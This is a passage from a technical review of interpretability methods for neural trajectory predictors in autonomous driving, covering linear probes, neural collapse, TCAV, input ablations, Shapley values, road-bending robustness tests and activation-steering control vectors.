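Within each category, one activation is low when the other is high. The second rule uses this pattern, which the centroids ignore. But a line is easy to fit to four samples with known labels, and it may misclassify a fifth. The guarantee covers only the linear classifier with the fewest errors on the data being classified. A real probe minimises cross-entropy on training samples, so it can still be less accurate than the centroids on test samples, especially for a rare category.

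Probes also avoid the scaling problem of semantic accuracy. If an engineer doubles one unit's activation, halving the probe's weight for that unit keeps its predictions the same. Probes still have trouble with a category that forms two clusters on either side of another category, because no single linear boundary can separate both clusters from the category between them.

Taş and Wagner cite *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning* (Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that the two measures are consistent. Ben-Shaul and colleagues trained convolutional image networks without class labels and found that centroid accuracy moved closer to probe accuracy during training. For the named image classes, however, the ratio of centroid accuracy to probe accuracy settled at only about 0.75. If that ratio held for a driving network, a probe accuracy of 0.80 would correspond to a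 semantic accuracy of 0.60.

### What probes find in attention-based predictors

Taş and Wagner probed three predictors, Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR, all of which use attention. The labels were the speed, acceleration and direction bins described earlier, plus the type of road user, such as vehicle or pedestrian. They trained the probes alongside the predictors but blocked the probes' errors from changing the predictors' weights.

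On Argoverse 2, all three models reached similar accuracies, though Wayformer did slightly better on acceleration and slightly worse on the type of road user. On the Waymo data, Taş and Wagner report similar scores after each of three successive modules in RedMotion's motion encoder. The score for direction reached about 0.80 early in training, while the scores for speed and acceleration kept improving. The type of road user was the easiest to read.

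These modules are close to the input. RedMotion's motion encoder processes only the track of the road user whose future it predicts, and the Wayformer activations come from a small network that prepares the motion data before any attention layer. The predictors also receive speed, acceleration and orientation as inputs. The results therefore show that these layers preserve a road user's own motion in an easily readable form. They can't show whether RedMotion distinguishes a cut-in from a slowdown, because the model receives information about other vehicles only after the layers that Taş and Wagner probed.

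The similar scores at neighbouring modules may not carry over to convolutional predictors. In one example, *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) trained a probe for a single image class on every layer of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The probe's accuracy reached 100% early, fell to 50% for a few layers, and then repeatedly jumped back up. A network can't recover information it has lost completely, so the class must have been present in the low-scoring layers in a form that a linear probe couldn't read, or bypassed them through the network's shortcut connections. A low score in one layer is weak evidence that a category is absent, and someone studying a convolutional predictor would need to probe every layer, not just a sample.

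### Do the activations collapse?

Taş and Wagner interpret their accuracies as a sign that the predictors "likely exhibit neural collapse toward interpretable features". This is a stronger claim than saying that the categories are readable. Neural collapse is the pattern described earlier, in which a classifier's activations gather around their class averages. *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* defines it as the variation within each class shrinking towards zero when training continues after the classifier stops making errors on the training samples.

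Class-distance normalized variance (CDNV) measures how far this has gone. For two classes it is

CDNV = (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

where σ² is the mean squared distance between a class's samples and its centroid. Full collapse gives zero. For RedMotion, Taş and Wagner report 0.95 on the Waymo data and 2.46 on Argoverse 2. At 0.95, a typical sample lies about as far from its own centroid as the other centroid does. At 2.46, it lies about 1.6 times as far away. Neither value is close to collapse.

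The reported CDNV values are in some doubt. Taş and Wagner get 0.95 for Waymo by dividing a variance of 10.68 by a "mean distance norm" of 11.24, which fits the formula only if 11.24 is already a squared distance. If it is the plain distance, the CDNV would be 0.08 for Waymo, which is much closer to collapse, and 1.06 for Argoverse 2. They also give one value per dataset without saying which set of labels it describes.

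A probe can still be accurate when the CDNV is high, because the CDNV counts variation in every direction, but only variation along the line between two centroids can move a sample across the boundary. Suppose the centroids are 1 apart and the CDNV is 0.95, with equal variation in both classes. If the variation is spread evenly over RedMotion's 128 activations, the variance along that line is 0.95/128, or 0.0074. The boundary is then almost six standard deviations from each centroid, and the nearest-centroid rule makes practically no errors. If all the variation lies along the line and each class is normally distributed, about 30% of the samples fall on the wrong side.

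Luthra and colleagues use a directional version of CDNV, which divides the variance of one class along the line between the two class centroids by the squared distance between them. They trained four image networks without labels, and the directional value fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13, while the ordinary CDNV fell only modestly. When the directional value is V and the centroids are known exactly, at most 4V/(1 + 4V) of a class's samples can lie closer to the other centroid, however the samples are distributed. For V = 0.031, this limit is 11%. The directional measure would have suited Taş and Wagner's argument better, but they report only the ordinary CDNV.

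With their probes, Taş and Wagner could read speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user from the same layer, which is also evidence against full collapse. Ben-Shaul and colleagues observe that a CDNV of zero means any two samples of a category have identical activations. If the layer had collapsed to speed classes, a fast car turning left and a fast car driving straight on would therefore have identical activations, and no probe could tell their directions apart. Luthra and colleagues show how one layer can support several sets of categories. They prove that if two sets of labels are balanced and independent, and the directional CDNV is small for both, the lines that separate the classes in one set must be nearly perpendicular to those in the other.

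Collapse would also tend to make a predictor less accurate. Cars at 26 and 49 km/h both count as moderate speed, but at constant speed they travel about 22 and 41 metres in 3 seconds. If a layer represented them identically, the decoder could not predict either path well unless it received the exact speed some other way.

### Masks for single filters

Probes combine all of a layer's activations. Network Dissection, a method for convolutional networks that process images, instead tests whether a single filter responds where a labelled feature appears. It enlarges the filter's activation map to the size of the image, keeps the positions where the activation exceeds a high threshold, and compares them with a mask of the pixels that show the feature. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one.

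Suppose an intersection covers the middle 16 cells of an 8 × 8 raster map. A filter exceeds its threshold in 12 cells, 10 of which lie inside the intersection's mask. The union contains 12 + 16 − 10 = 18 cells, so the IoU is 10/18, or 0.56. On a second map, which shows a straight road with no intersection, the same filter exceeds its threshold in 6 cells. These enlarge the union to 24 cells, so the IoU over both maps drops to 10/24, or 0.42. A filter that was active everywhere would score 16/64, or 0.25, on the first map without detecting anything.

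Raster maps suit this method because the program that draws the lanes and road edges can also produce the masks. But a high score on these drawn maps is not very impressive, because the filter may be responding to the colour or shape that the designer chose for intersections. The score is little evidence of what the network has learned about how people drive through them. A camera-based predictor such as BEEF would be a harder test, but someone would first have to outline the intersections in the video.

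Deo and Trivedi's network fits the method less well. After the first convolution, its activation maps have only one column, so a mask can show how far along the road a vehicle is but not its lane. Events are hard to capture with masks in any format. A mask could cover the car that is cutting in, but a filter that responds to every car would also overlap with it. If three filters together encode "intersection", each may score poorly on its own, even though a linear probe could recover the category from all three.

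### Directions for concepts

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs examples instead of masks. Taş and Wagner describe it as a way to measure how much high-level concepts influence a model's decisions. A researcher collects scenes that show the concept and random scenes for comparison, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept activation vector v. Up to this point the method is a linear probe. It then measures how the output would respond to a small step along v:

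S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here h is one output of the network, computed from the layer's activations a(x) for scene x, and ∇h contains the rate at which h changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of scenes for which S is positive.

A trajectory predictor outputs many coordinates, so the researcher has to choose a single number for h. In Deo and Trivedi's network, h could be the score for "braking" before it becomes a probability. Suppose the cut-in vector points along the weights (3, 2) from the example above. Scaled to length 1, it is (0.83, 0.55). In one scene, the braking score rises by 2 per unit of the first activation and falls by 1 per unit of the second. Then S = 2 × 0.83 − 0.55 = 1.11, so a small step towards "cut-in" makes predicted braking more likely. If S is positive in 80 of 100 scenes, the TCAV score is 0.8. The researcher would repeat the calculation with vectors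 that separate one random set of scenes from another, to see how often such a score arises by chance.

Unlike probe accuracy, this score depends on the rest of the network. If moving the activations along v doesn't change the decoder's output, S is zero in every scene. A high score is harder to interpret, because cut-ins usually come with a short gap to the car ahead. The direction v may therefore point partly towards "short gap", and a high braking score may come only from that part. S also measures only the effect of very small steps along v. Adding a larger vector to the activations and recomputing the path, as Taş and Wagner did with their control vectors, is a more direct test.

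### What to compare a score with

The simplest baseline is to always answer with the most common class. Taş and Wagner publish the share of each class, which allows a comparison with this baseline for three of their accuracies. The last column of the table shows how many of the baseline's errors the probe avoids, assuming that the validation samples have the same class shares as the whole dataset.

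| Label and data | Probe accuracy | Largest class | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, Waymo | 0.945 | low speed, 0.62 | 86% |
| Direction, Waymo | about 0.80 | straight, 0.49 | about 61% |
| Speed, Argoverse 2 with shortened tracks | 0.753 | low speed, 0.53 | 47% |

All three probes clearly beat always guessing the most common answer. On Argoverse 2, however, that guess already scores 0.53, which makes the probe's 0.753 look much less impressive.

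Comparing a probe's score with its score on an untrained network of the same architecture shows how much of the score is due to training. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* reports that in a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers while all the network's weights were still random. Random filters followed by a non-linear function can spread the input out so that it is easier to classify linearly. A probe for a driving category could likewise improve from layer to layer even if the network had learned nothing about traffic.

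A layer's probe score also needs to be compared with the score of a probe on the raw input. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of 64 squares around the car a surrounding vehicle would occupy 1 to 4 seconds later. They subtracted the score of a linear probe on the raw input from each probe's score. Their networks were also attention-based: a driving policy that imitates recorded drivers, a policy trained by trial and error in simulation, and SMART, a trajectory predictor. Probes on the trained layers scored higher than those on the raw input, but the imitation policy's gain was largest on straight driving and much smaller on turns and reversing. Its gain also shrank for predictions further ahead, whereas SMART's held steady or rose slightly.

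A layer can't add information about the scene, so if a linear probe does better on a layer than on the input, the network has rearranged the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. This comparison could matter for RedMotion because its direction label is based on the total change in heading, which is the sum of differences between successive headings. A linear probe on the raw track might therefore separate left, straight and right almost as well as one on the trained layer.

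Random labels test whether a probe is flexible enough to fit anything. A linear probe on 112 activations can fit every yes-or-no labelling of 113 samples, unless the samples lie in a special arrangement. High training accuracy on a small category therefore doesn't show that the layer encodes it, so test accuracy is the better measure. Test accuracy can also mislead on freeway data, where segments from the same drive start a tenth of a second apart. If neighbouring segments fall in both the training and test sets, the probe can fit the event instead of the category. Retraining the probe with one random label per event would reveal this, because test accuracy should fall to chance unless the probe is fitting individual events.

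Ben-Shaul and colleagues used a more demanding kind of random label, the outputs of a second image network at different stages of its training. Before training, these outputs are a fixed function of the image but match no category that people would name. As the first network trained, the probes improved much more on the meaningful labels than on the arbitrary ones. A similar result for cut-ins would show that a predictor's layer encodes them better than arbitrary divisions of the scenes, and does not merely preserve enough of the input to support any division.

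Taş and Wagner report none of the last three comparisons. Their accuracies show that the motion categories are readable, but not how much of that readability comes from training.

### Why a readable category may be unused

A linear probe can accurately decode a concept that the model does not use in its prediction. Suppose a layer has two activations, where a₁ is high when the gap to the car ahead is short, and a₂ is 1 if that car has just arrived from the left lane and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the decoder predicts the vehicle will cover 40 − 20a₁ metres in the next 3 seconds. A probe can identify "cut-in left" from a₂ without error, but changing a₂ from 0 to 1 does not change the predicted distance.

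Even with the second unit removed, a probe may still identify most cut-ins. If the first unit's activation averages 0.8 in cut-ins and 0.3 elsewhere, for example, a boundary at 0.55 may be enough. The decoder uses this activation, but it would predict the same distance for any scene with an equally short gap, whether or not a vehicle had cut in. The researcher would then be applying the label "cut-in" to something the network treats only as a short gap.

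Training does little to remove such leftovers, because the objective penalises errors in the forecast and information that the decoder ignores causes none. If a category becomes easier to read during training, that is some evidence that it helps with the task, since the network has used part of its capacity on it. But the change may also be a by-product. For example, a network that learns to compute gaps and closing speeds will make cut-ins more readable, because they depend on both. A low probe score doesn't show that a category is unused either, since later layers can combine activations in ways that a linear probe can't.

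Jeon and colleagues used probes to alter activations as well as read them. They added the probe's weight vector for a different future position, scaled by a chosen strength, to one surrounding vehicle's activations in an early layer. They then checked whether a second probe, in a later layer, decoded a different plan for the autonomous vehicle. In some scenes they moved the surrounding vehicle's predicted position into the autonomous vehicle's path, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction.

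| Network | Scenes tested | Scenes in which the plan read by the second probe changed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 59 | 36 |
| Policy trained in simulation | 58 | 37 |
| SMART | 64 | 40 |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that predictions about other vehicles causally affect the car's plan. The changes support this in a little over 60% of the scenes. In the remaining 68, the network's representation of the other vehicle changed but the decoded plan did not. Some of these scenes may not have required a different plan, and Jeon and colleagues note that the plan sometimes stays roughly right even when the network mispredicts the other vehicle. Testing vectors of the same length in random directions would show how often any disturbance of that size changes the plan.

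This experiment measures its outcome with a second probe, on a later layer. A change in that probe's output shows that the disturbance reached the later layer, but the plan decoded there may differ from the path the network finally outputs.

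## Whether predictors rely on lanes, intersections and other vehicles

A researcher can change a predictor's input instead of its activations and compare the paths it outputs. This test needs no second probe because it measures the forecast directly. It shows whether the forecast depends on a lane or a neighbouring vehicle, but not which layer represents it.

### How a raster map shows the road

*Uncertainty-aware Short-term Motion Prediction of Traffic Actors for Autonomous Driving* (Djuric, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018) describes a raster-map predictor that Uber tested on self-driving vehicles. For each vehicle whose path the network predicts, a program draws a separate image of 300 × 300 pixels, which covers a 30-metre square at 10 centimetres per pixel. The vehicle always points up, with 25 metres of road ahead of it and 5 metres behind. The program paints large areas such as the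 road surface first, then finer details such as lanes and vehicles on top.

Suppose a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide approaches an intersection at 8 metres per second. The table shows what the program would draw, assuming it treats straight ahead as 0° when it converts lane directions to colours.

| Part of the scene | What appears in the image |
|---|---|
| The car | A red box, 45 × 18 pixels |
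| Its positions over the previous 0.4 seconds | Four darker red boxes, each 8 pixels further down |
| Its own lane | A red line (0°) |
| The oncoming lane | A cyan line (180°) |
| A lane crossing from right to left | A yellow-green line (90°) |
| A crosswalk 12 metres ahead | A band in the crosswalk colour, 120 pixels above the car's centre |
| Any other vehicle | A yellow box |

The older boxes overlap the newest one. If the newest lies on top, only a strip 8 pixels wide remains visible of each older box. The width of the strips shows the car's speed, so at 4 metres per second they would be 4 pixels wide. The network can also receive the speed, acceleration and rate of turning as separate numbers.

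The image does not label intersections, so the network has to infer them from crossing lines of different colours, and perhaps from the crosswalks around them. Where two lane lines cross, each pixel can show only one direction. *Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska et al., 2022) adds that raster maps capture long-range interactions poorly. The image can also be too short to contain a car's whole future path. At a constant 10 metres per second, a car covers 30 metres in the 3 seconds that the network predicts, so its path ends 5 metres beyond the upper edge.

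A convolutional network turns the image into a list of features, and further layers compute 30 future positions from these features. Djuric and colleagues' network predicts only one path, which they consider inadequate for longer forecasts. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018) keeps the raster image as input but predicts several possible paths.

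### Training with and without the map

Djuric and colleagues trained versions of their predictor with different inputs. All the versions were based on AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier. The table gives average errors in metres over the 3 seconds. Along-track error is how far the predicted position is ahead of or behind the car's actual position, and cross-track error is how far it is to one side.

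| Input | Total error | Along-track | Cross-track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image without past positions | 3.14 | 3.11 | 0.35 |
| Image with past positions | 1.24 | 1.23 | 0.22 |
| Image without past positions, plus speed, acceleration and turning | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Image with past positions, plus speed, acceleration and turning | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Speed, acceleration and turning only (linear model) | 1.19 | 1.03 | 0.43 |

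They did not train the convolutional network without the map, but the first and last rows give weak evidence that it uses the lanes. Without information about motion, the network can't predict how far the car will travel, but its cross-track error is still lower than that of the linear model, which receives the rate of turning but no map. The drawn lanes are the most likely reason, although the network also receives the positions of other vehicles and can compute more complicated functions.

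Pan, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Lane-Attention*, rebuilt Djuric and colleagues' raster network and compared it with an LSTM that receives only the past track. The raster network's position error after 3 seconds was 3.18 metres, 5% less than the LSTM's 3.34 metres. Its average error over the 3 seconds was slightly higher (1.40 metres against 1.33). Pan and colleagues' own model, which receives lanes as lists of points and uses attention, had an error of 2.13 metres after 3 seconds. The lanes therefore contained useful information that the raster network mostly did not use. However, Pan and colleagues did not have the original code or data, and their raster network may have been less accurate because it had to infer past motion from faded boxes.

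Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-modal Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, made a closer comparison by reporting their predictor's errors with and without the map image on recordings from Beijing. The predictor uses a convolutional network for the map image, an LSTM for the tracks, and attention for the interactions between road users. The table shows the final error after 3 seconds for the closest of five predicted paths.

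| Road user | Without map image | With map image | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2.553 | 2.395 | 6.2% |
| Cyclists | 2.192 | 2.164 | 1.3% |
| Pedestrians | 1.115 | 1.113 | 0.2% |

The differences are consistent with lanes constraining cars more than pedestrians, though Dong and colleagues add that their map has few markings for pedestrians. Their map image also shows nearby road users as boxes, so some of the improvement could come from the boxes.

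An average error can hide a large effect in a few scenes. In 81.5% of Pan and colleagues' samples, vehicles mostly drive along the road, where the past track often predicts the next 3 seconds well. A map that helped only at turns would barely change the average. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues report errors for turns separately.

### Shapley values for the past track and neighbouring vehicles

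Training a second network without an input shows how useful the input can be, but not how much the first network depends on it. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, instead removed inputs from trained predictors and measured the loss of accuracy. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Here the input features are the players, and accuracy is the payout. The value for feature i is

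φᵢ = Σ [ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)] / [n · C(n − 1, |S|)], summed over all sets S of features without i

Here, n is the number of features, ν(S) is the performance when the predictor receives only the features in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S. The value is the average improvement from adding feature i, with every set size weighted equally.

Suppose a predictor's error is 10 metres with no features, 2 metres with the past track, 10 metres with only a neighbouring vehicle, and 1 metre with both. Adding the neighbour reduces the error by 0 metres without the track and by 1 metre with it, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5 metres. Adding the track reduces the error by 8 metres without the neighbour and by 9 metres with it, so its value is 8.5 metres. The two values add up to the full reduction of 9 metres.

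Makansi and colleagues removed the past track by replacing it with that of a stationary road user, and removed a neighbour by cutting its connection to the predicted road user in the network's graph. They averaged each scene's highest neighbour value over all scenes. The highest of several values tends to be positive even when they vary randomly around zero, so they also added a neighbour from another time or scene for comparison.

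On nuScenes, an urban driving dataset, and on two datasets of mostly pedestrians and cyclists, the past track contributed by far the most. Real neighbours contributed almost nothing, about as much as random ones, though they did matter in basketball recordings. The table gives the final error of the closest predicted path for Trajectron++, an existing predictor, and for a version that Makansi and colleagues strengthened.

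| Predictor and data | With neighbours | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Strengthened version, nuScenes | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Trajectron++, basketball | 5.31 | 8.98 |
| Strengthened version, basketball | 5.22 | 11.18 |

The basketball results show that these designs can learn to use neighbours when doing so improves their predictions. The nuScenes results average over vehicles and pedestrians, so a small effect for vehicles could go unnoticed.

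These findings may not carry over to convolutional predictors of freeway traffic. Trajectron++ processes tracks with an LSTM, and PECNet, another predictor in the study, combines neighbours with attention. Only Social-STGCNN relies on convolution, but it applies it to a graph of people instead of an image, and Makansi and colleagues tested it only on pedestrians. In Deo and Trivedi's freeway experiments, including neighbouring vehicles reduced the prediction error at 5 seconds by about 30%. That comparison used separately trained networks, but the gain is hard to explain unless the convolutional network used the information about neighbouring vehicles.

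Makansi and colleagues also measure how much each neighbour contributes to accuracy, not how much it changes the predicted path. If a neighbour improves the prediction half the time and worsens it the other half, its average contribution can be close to zero even though the network responds to it. Near-zero values therefore show that the network gains little accuracy from neighbours, but not that it ignores them.

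*Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, by Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues, cites the study by Makansi and colleagues as evidence that road layout has little influence on predictors, but Makansi and colleagues did not calculate a value for the map.

### Bending the road ahead

*Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2021) bends the road to test its influence on predictions. The program leaves the road unchanged up to 5 metres ahead of the vehicle and shifts each point beyond that sideways. In one example, a point x metres past the 5-metre mark shifts by 0.002x³ metres for the first 10 metres, after which the road continues straight at the angle it has reached. A point 25 metres ahead of the vehicle therefore moves 8 metres to the side. Other versions contain two opposite turns or a series of ripples.

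If the car would be going too fast for the sharpest bend, the program reduces the speed in the car's past track. The maximum speed is √(μgR), where μ is the friction coefficient (0.7), g is gravitational acceleration and R is the radius of the bend. For a radius of 20 metres, this is about 11.7 metres per second.

Bahari and colleagues tested three predictors on Argoverse, a collection of urban driving data. Each predictor received 2 seconds of past motion and predicted the next 3 seconds. For each scene and predictor, the researchers searched for the bend that put the most predicted points off the road. The table gives the percentage of scenes with at least one predicted point off the road.

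| Predictor | Original roads | Altered roads | Altered roads, without trivial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2 | 82 | 99 |
| WIMP | 1 | 63 | 82 |
| LaneGCN | 1 | 66 | 81 |
| Rule-based lane follower | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A scene is trivial if almost no bend could cause an error, for example because the car is stationary. The bends were the worst that the search found, but they were physically possible to drive, since the rule-based model stayed on every road. With the gentlest bends, LaneGCN left the road in 8% of scenes.

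LaneGCN applies convolution to a graph of lanes, WIMP uses attention, and DATF generates paths with a flow-based model, so all three differ in design from Djuric and colleagues' raster network. Bahari and colleagues explain how to bend a raster map by moving its coloured pixels, but they report no results for raster maps.

They suspect that the networks learned little from the road because the past track is usually enough to predict the future. *Stay on Track* (2023) similarly describes past motion as a potentially misleading cue, especially just before a turn. However, a predictor can have a high off-road rate even if it uses the map. If the road shifts by 8 metres and the predicted path shifts by only 5, the network has responded to the map, but the path may still leave the road. Measuring how far the path moves when the road moves would distinguish a predictor that responds too little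 to the map from one that ignores it.

*A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) repeated the test with two attention-based predictors, but averaged the results over different bends instead of selecting the worst one. On Argoverse 2, altering the roads raised the off-road measure from 0.30 to 1.19 for Autobots and from 0.68 to 4.16 for Wayformer. Training Wayformer with extra penalties, including one for leaving the road, lowered its values to 0.44 on the original roads and 3.53 on the altered ones. Altering the roads now raised the measure eightfold instead of sixfold, so a penalty for leaving the road can reduce errors without making the predictor much less sensitive to unfamiliar bends.

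### Heat maps of influential pixels

Djuric and colleagues made heat maps for their convolutional predictor by moving a black square 15 pixels (1.5 metres) wide over the raster image. At each position they ran the network again and recorded how far the predicted path moved.

Djuric and colleagues show three scenes. When a car entered the road across oncoming lanes, the predicted path depended most on the oncoming lane and the vehicles ahead. For a right turn, it depended on nearby vehicles and the crosswalks in the turn lane. For a fast car avoiding an obstacle, it depended on the obstacle and the lane further ahead. They take this as confirmation that the network learned what experienced drivers know.

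The maps are direct evidence that those pixels affected the output, but three scenes are too few to show how often this happens. The maps also don't show how the network uses the pixels. Covering a crosswalk might change the path because the network associates crosswalks with pedestrians, or because it uses them to locate intersections. Filter-to-mask overlap could help identify the feature, but not its effect on the path. The square can also miss an influence, because it covers little more than a quarter of a car 4.5 metres long, and the rest of the box may be enough for the network to respond as before.

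Makansi and colleagues note that the results of these methods depend on how the researcher disturbs the input, so a grey square might produce a different map. Other methods work backwards from the output through the layers to calculate a heat map. Two of them, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, fail a check called implementation invariance. To pass, a method must produce identical heat maps for any two networks that give identical outputs for every input. A method that fails can assign different importance to a lane in two predictors that always respond to it in the same way.

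Another check replaces the trained weights with random ones. If the heat map hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network has learned. A method that mostly traces edges would fail this check, but its heat maps could still look convincing on a raster map, where the edges are the outlines of lanes and vehicles. Moving a square over the image is less vulnerable because it measures changes in the network's output, but Djuric and colleagues don't report the check.

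### The objection that altered inputs are unnatural

If blanking out the map input raises a trained predictor's error, the network may have relied on the lanes, or it may have failed because its training data contained no blank maps. Placing a black square in the middle of a lane leaves the same ambiguity, because no road in the training data had such a gap.

Training a second network without the map, as in Dong and colleagues' comparison, avoids testing a network on unfamiliar inputs. However, the second network can learn to extract more from the past track, so its error doesn't show what the original network would do without lanes.

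Removing a neighbour is easier to defend, because traffic without that vehicle is an ordinary scene. In the basketball data, where neighbours matter, Makansi and colleagues also replaced neighbours with random ones from other games and reached the same conclusions as when they removed them. They did not test replacement on driving data.

Bahari and colleagues respond by replacing the road with another plausible one. They searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for places that resembled their altered scenes, and found real roads on which LaneGCN also failed. This supports the claim that the road shapes are realistic, but they show only selected examples, including successes, and give no failure rate. The maps contain roads but no recorded drives, so the combination of road and past track may still be artificial. For example, a driver usually brakes when approaching a sharp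 bend, whereas their program slows down the whole past track.

Training LaneGCN for 10 more rounds on a mixture of original and altered scenes reduced the share of altered scenes with an off-road prediction from 66% to 46%, while the average error on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 metres. The network could evidently learn to use the bends, so part of the original failure came from the training data rather than missing information in the input. This result fits both explanations, since training on such scenes teaches the network to rely more on the road and also makes it familiar with the alterations.

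Raster maps allow a more natural test, because a program draws them. An engineer could remove the side roads and crosswalks from the map data and redraw the scene as a straight road. If a probe's output changed from "intersection" to "straight road" but the predicted path stayed the same, the probe could read the category from the network, but the predictor would not be using it in that scene. The engineer would need to test many scenes, including turns, since an intersection may have no effect on a car that drives straight through. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues test a graph-based predictor with related edits, such as hiding parts of the scene and adding or removing vehicles.

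### Teaching a network the regions of an intersection

Xiao, Yuille and Chen (2023), in *Learning Road Scene-level Representations via Semantic Region Prediction*, trained a network to recognise parts of the road and tested whether this helped it predict the driver's intention. The network combines a convolutional image network with a recurrent one and takes camera video instead of raster maps. It was trained on the Honda recordings also used for BEEF.

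Xiao and colleagues divide a four-way intersection into 13 regions. All drivers share the approach region, and each action (left, straight or right) has four regions of its own: the first crosswalk, the area between the crosswalks, the second crosswalk and the road beyond it. Roads without an intersection have 5 regions. A program labelled the intersection videos by reconstructing the scene in 3D and locating the camera relative to the crosswalks. It was 76.4% accurate on 100 clips that people also labelled. Some errors occurred because it mistook arrows and lane lines for crosswalks.

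The table gives the mean average precision for the region predictions, multiplied by 100. Random ranking would score about 100 divided by the number of regions.

| Road type | Current region | Future regions | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection (13 regions) | 26.4 | 24.5 | about 7.7 |
| Other roads (5 regions) | 51.2 | 53.8 | about 20 |

Xiao and colleagues call the intersection results unsatisfactory. One difficulty is that the same crosswalk is labeled differently depending on where the driver is about to go, so the network often has to predict the turn before it can classify the current region.

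They then trained what is effectively a linear probe on the network's hidden state to predict five intentions, which are the three actions at an intersection and lane changes to either side. They compared the network with a similar one that had learned to predict trajectories instead of regions, and with an ordinary LSTM. The scores are again mean average precision.

| Network | Honda data | Honda scenes with interactions | nuScenes |
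|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 51.5 | 62.4 | 62.0 |
| Trained on trajectories | 47.5 | 57.2 | 58.7 |
| Trained on regions | 57.9 | 69.5 | 66.7 |

Learning regions helped on both datasets, even though the network had no extra training on nuScenes. The region labels already contain the driver's action, which makes the gain less surprising. For example, a network that correctly predicts "first crosswalk, left turn" has also predicted the driver's intention to turn left.

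The trajectory-trained network is more like the predictors that Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe want to explain. Its lower score suggests that learning to predict positions doesn't necessarily make a driver's intention easy to read from the hidden state.

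## Changing internal activations and routing decisions through concepts

Editing the input shows whether a forecast depends on a neighbouring car, and a probe shows whether a layer contains the category "cut-in". To find out whether the forecast depends on that category in that layer, a researcher can edit the activations themselves. The researcher runs a scene through the predictor up to the chosen layer, shifts the activations in the category's direction, and lets the remaining layers compute a new path. With a for the activations, v for the direction, τ for the strength of the shift and g for the rest of the network,

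effect = g(a + τv) − g(a)

If the later layers ignore the direction, the effect is zero.

The result depends on how the researcher chooses v. In the earlier invented example, the decoder predicts a distance of 40 − 20a₁ metres, where a₁ is high when the gap ahead is short, and ignores a₂, which is 1 after a cut-in from the left. Suppose v is the difference between the average activations in cut-ins and in other scenes. If a₁ averages 0.8 in cut-ins and 0.3 elsewhere, v is (0.5, 1), and adding it shortens the predicted distance by 10 metres. The whole reduction comes from a₁, because a short gap usually accompanies a cut-in, but a researcher could wrongly conclude that the decoder slows the car in response to the cut-in itself.

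### Control vectors in attention-based predictors

Taş and Wagner used four pairs of opposing categories: low and high speed, decelerating and accelerating, turning left and turning right, and pedestrian and vehicle. For each pair, they took 128 activations per sample from the last module of the motion encoder, at the most recent time step, and subtracted the activations for one category from those for the other. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the single direction along which these differences vary most, rather than averaging them, which would give the difference between the two centroids. They multiplied the resulting control vector by τ and added it to the activations at every past time step.

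For one car at an intersection, the acceleration vector produced strong braking at τ = −20 but only moderate acceleration at τ = 100. In another scene, where the network had predicted a right turn, the speed vector made the predicted car slower or faster, and the faster car also took a different route that fitted the lanes. The later layers evidently combined the new speed with the map instead of only stretching the old path.

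Taş and Wagner also show an example for the left-right vector, but they measured how the forecast changes with τ only for speed. Between −50% and +50%, the predicted speed changed almost in proportion to τ.

Taş and Wagner also tested the speed vector on altered recordings in which the road users followed their real paths at half speed. Setting τ = −50 reduced the predictor's average error, measured on the closest of its six paths, from 3.27 metres to 1.17 metres. The vector therefore slows the predicted motion by about the right amount and keeps it close to the right path. However, they knew the size of the slowdown in advance, and an engineer who knew it could slow the predicted paths directly, without changing the activations.

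### What sparse autoencoders add to the control vectors

A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activations through units of which only a few should be active at once, in the hope that each unit has one meaning. An encoder computes

s = ReLU(W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a decoder reconstructs a from s. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and large values of s. Taş and Wagner encoded the opposing samples, applied PCA to the differences between their sparse versions, and decoded the result into a control vector with 128 numbers. The predictor uses only the finished vector, so the autoencoder adds practically no computing time.

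The table compares several ways of making the speed vector. The correlation measures how linear the relationship is between τ and the change in predicted speed.

| Method | Correlation | Correlation squared | Reported R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA only | 0.988 | 0.976 | 0.969 |
| Sparse autoencoder, 128 units | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| Sparse autoencoder, 16 units | 0.982 | 0.964 | 0.770 |
| Convolutional sparse autoencoder | 0.986 | 0.972 | 0.383 |
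| Koopman autoencoder | 0.991 | 0.982 | −0.057 |

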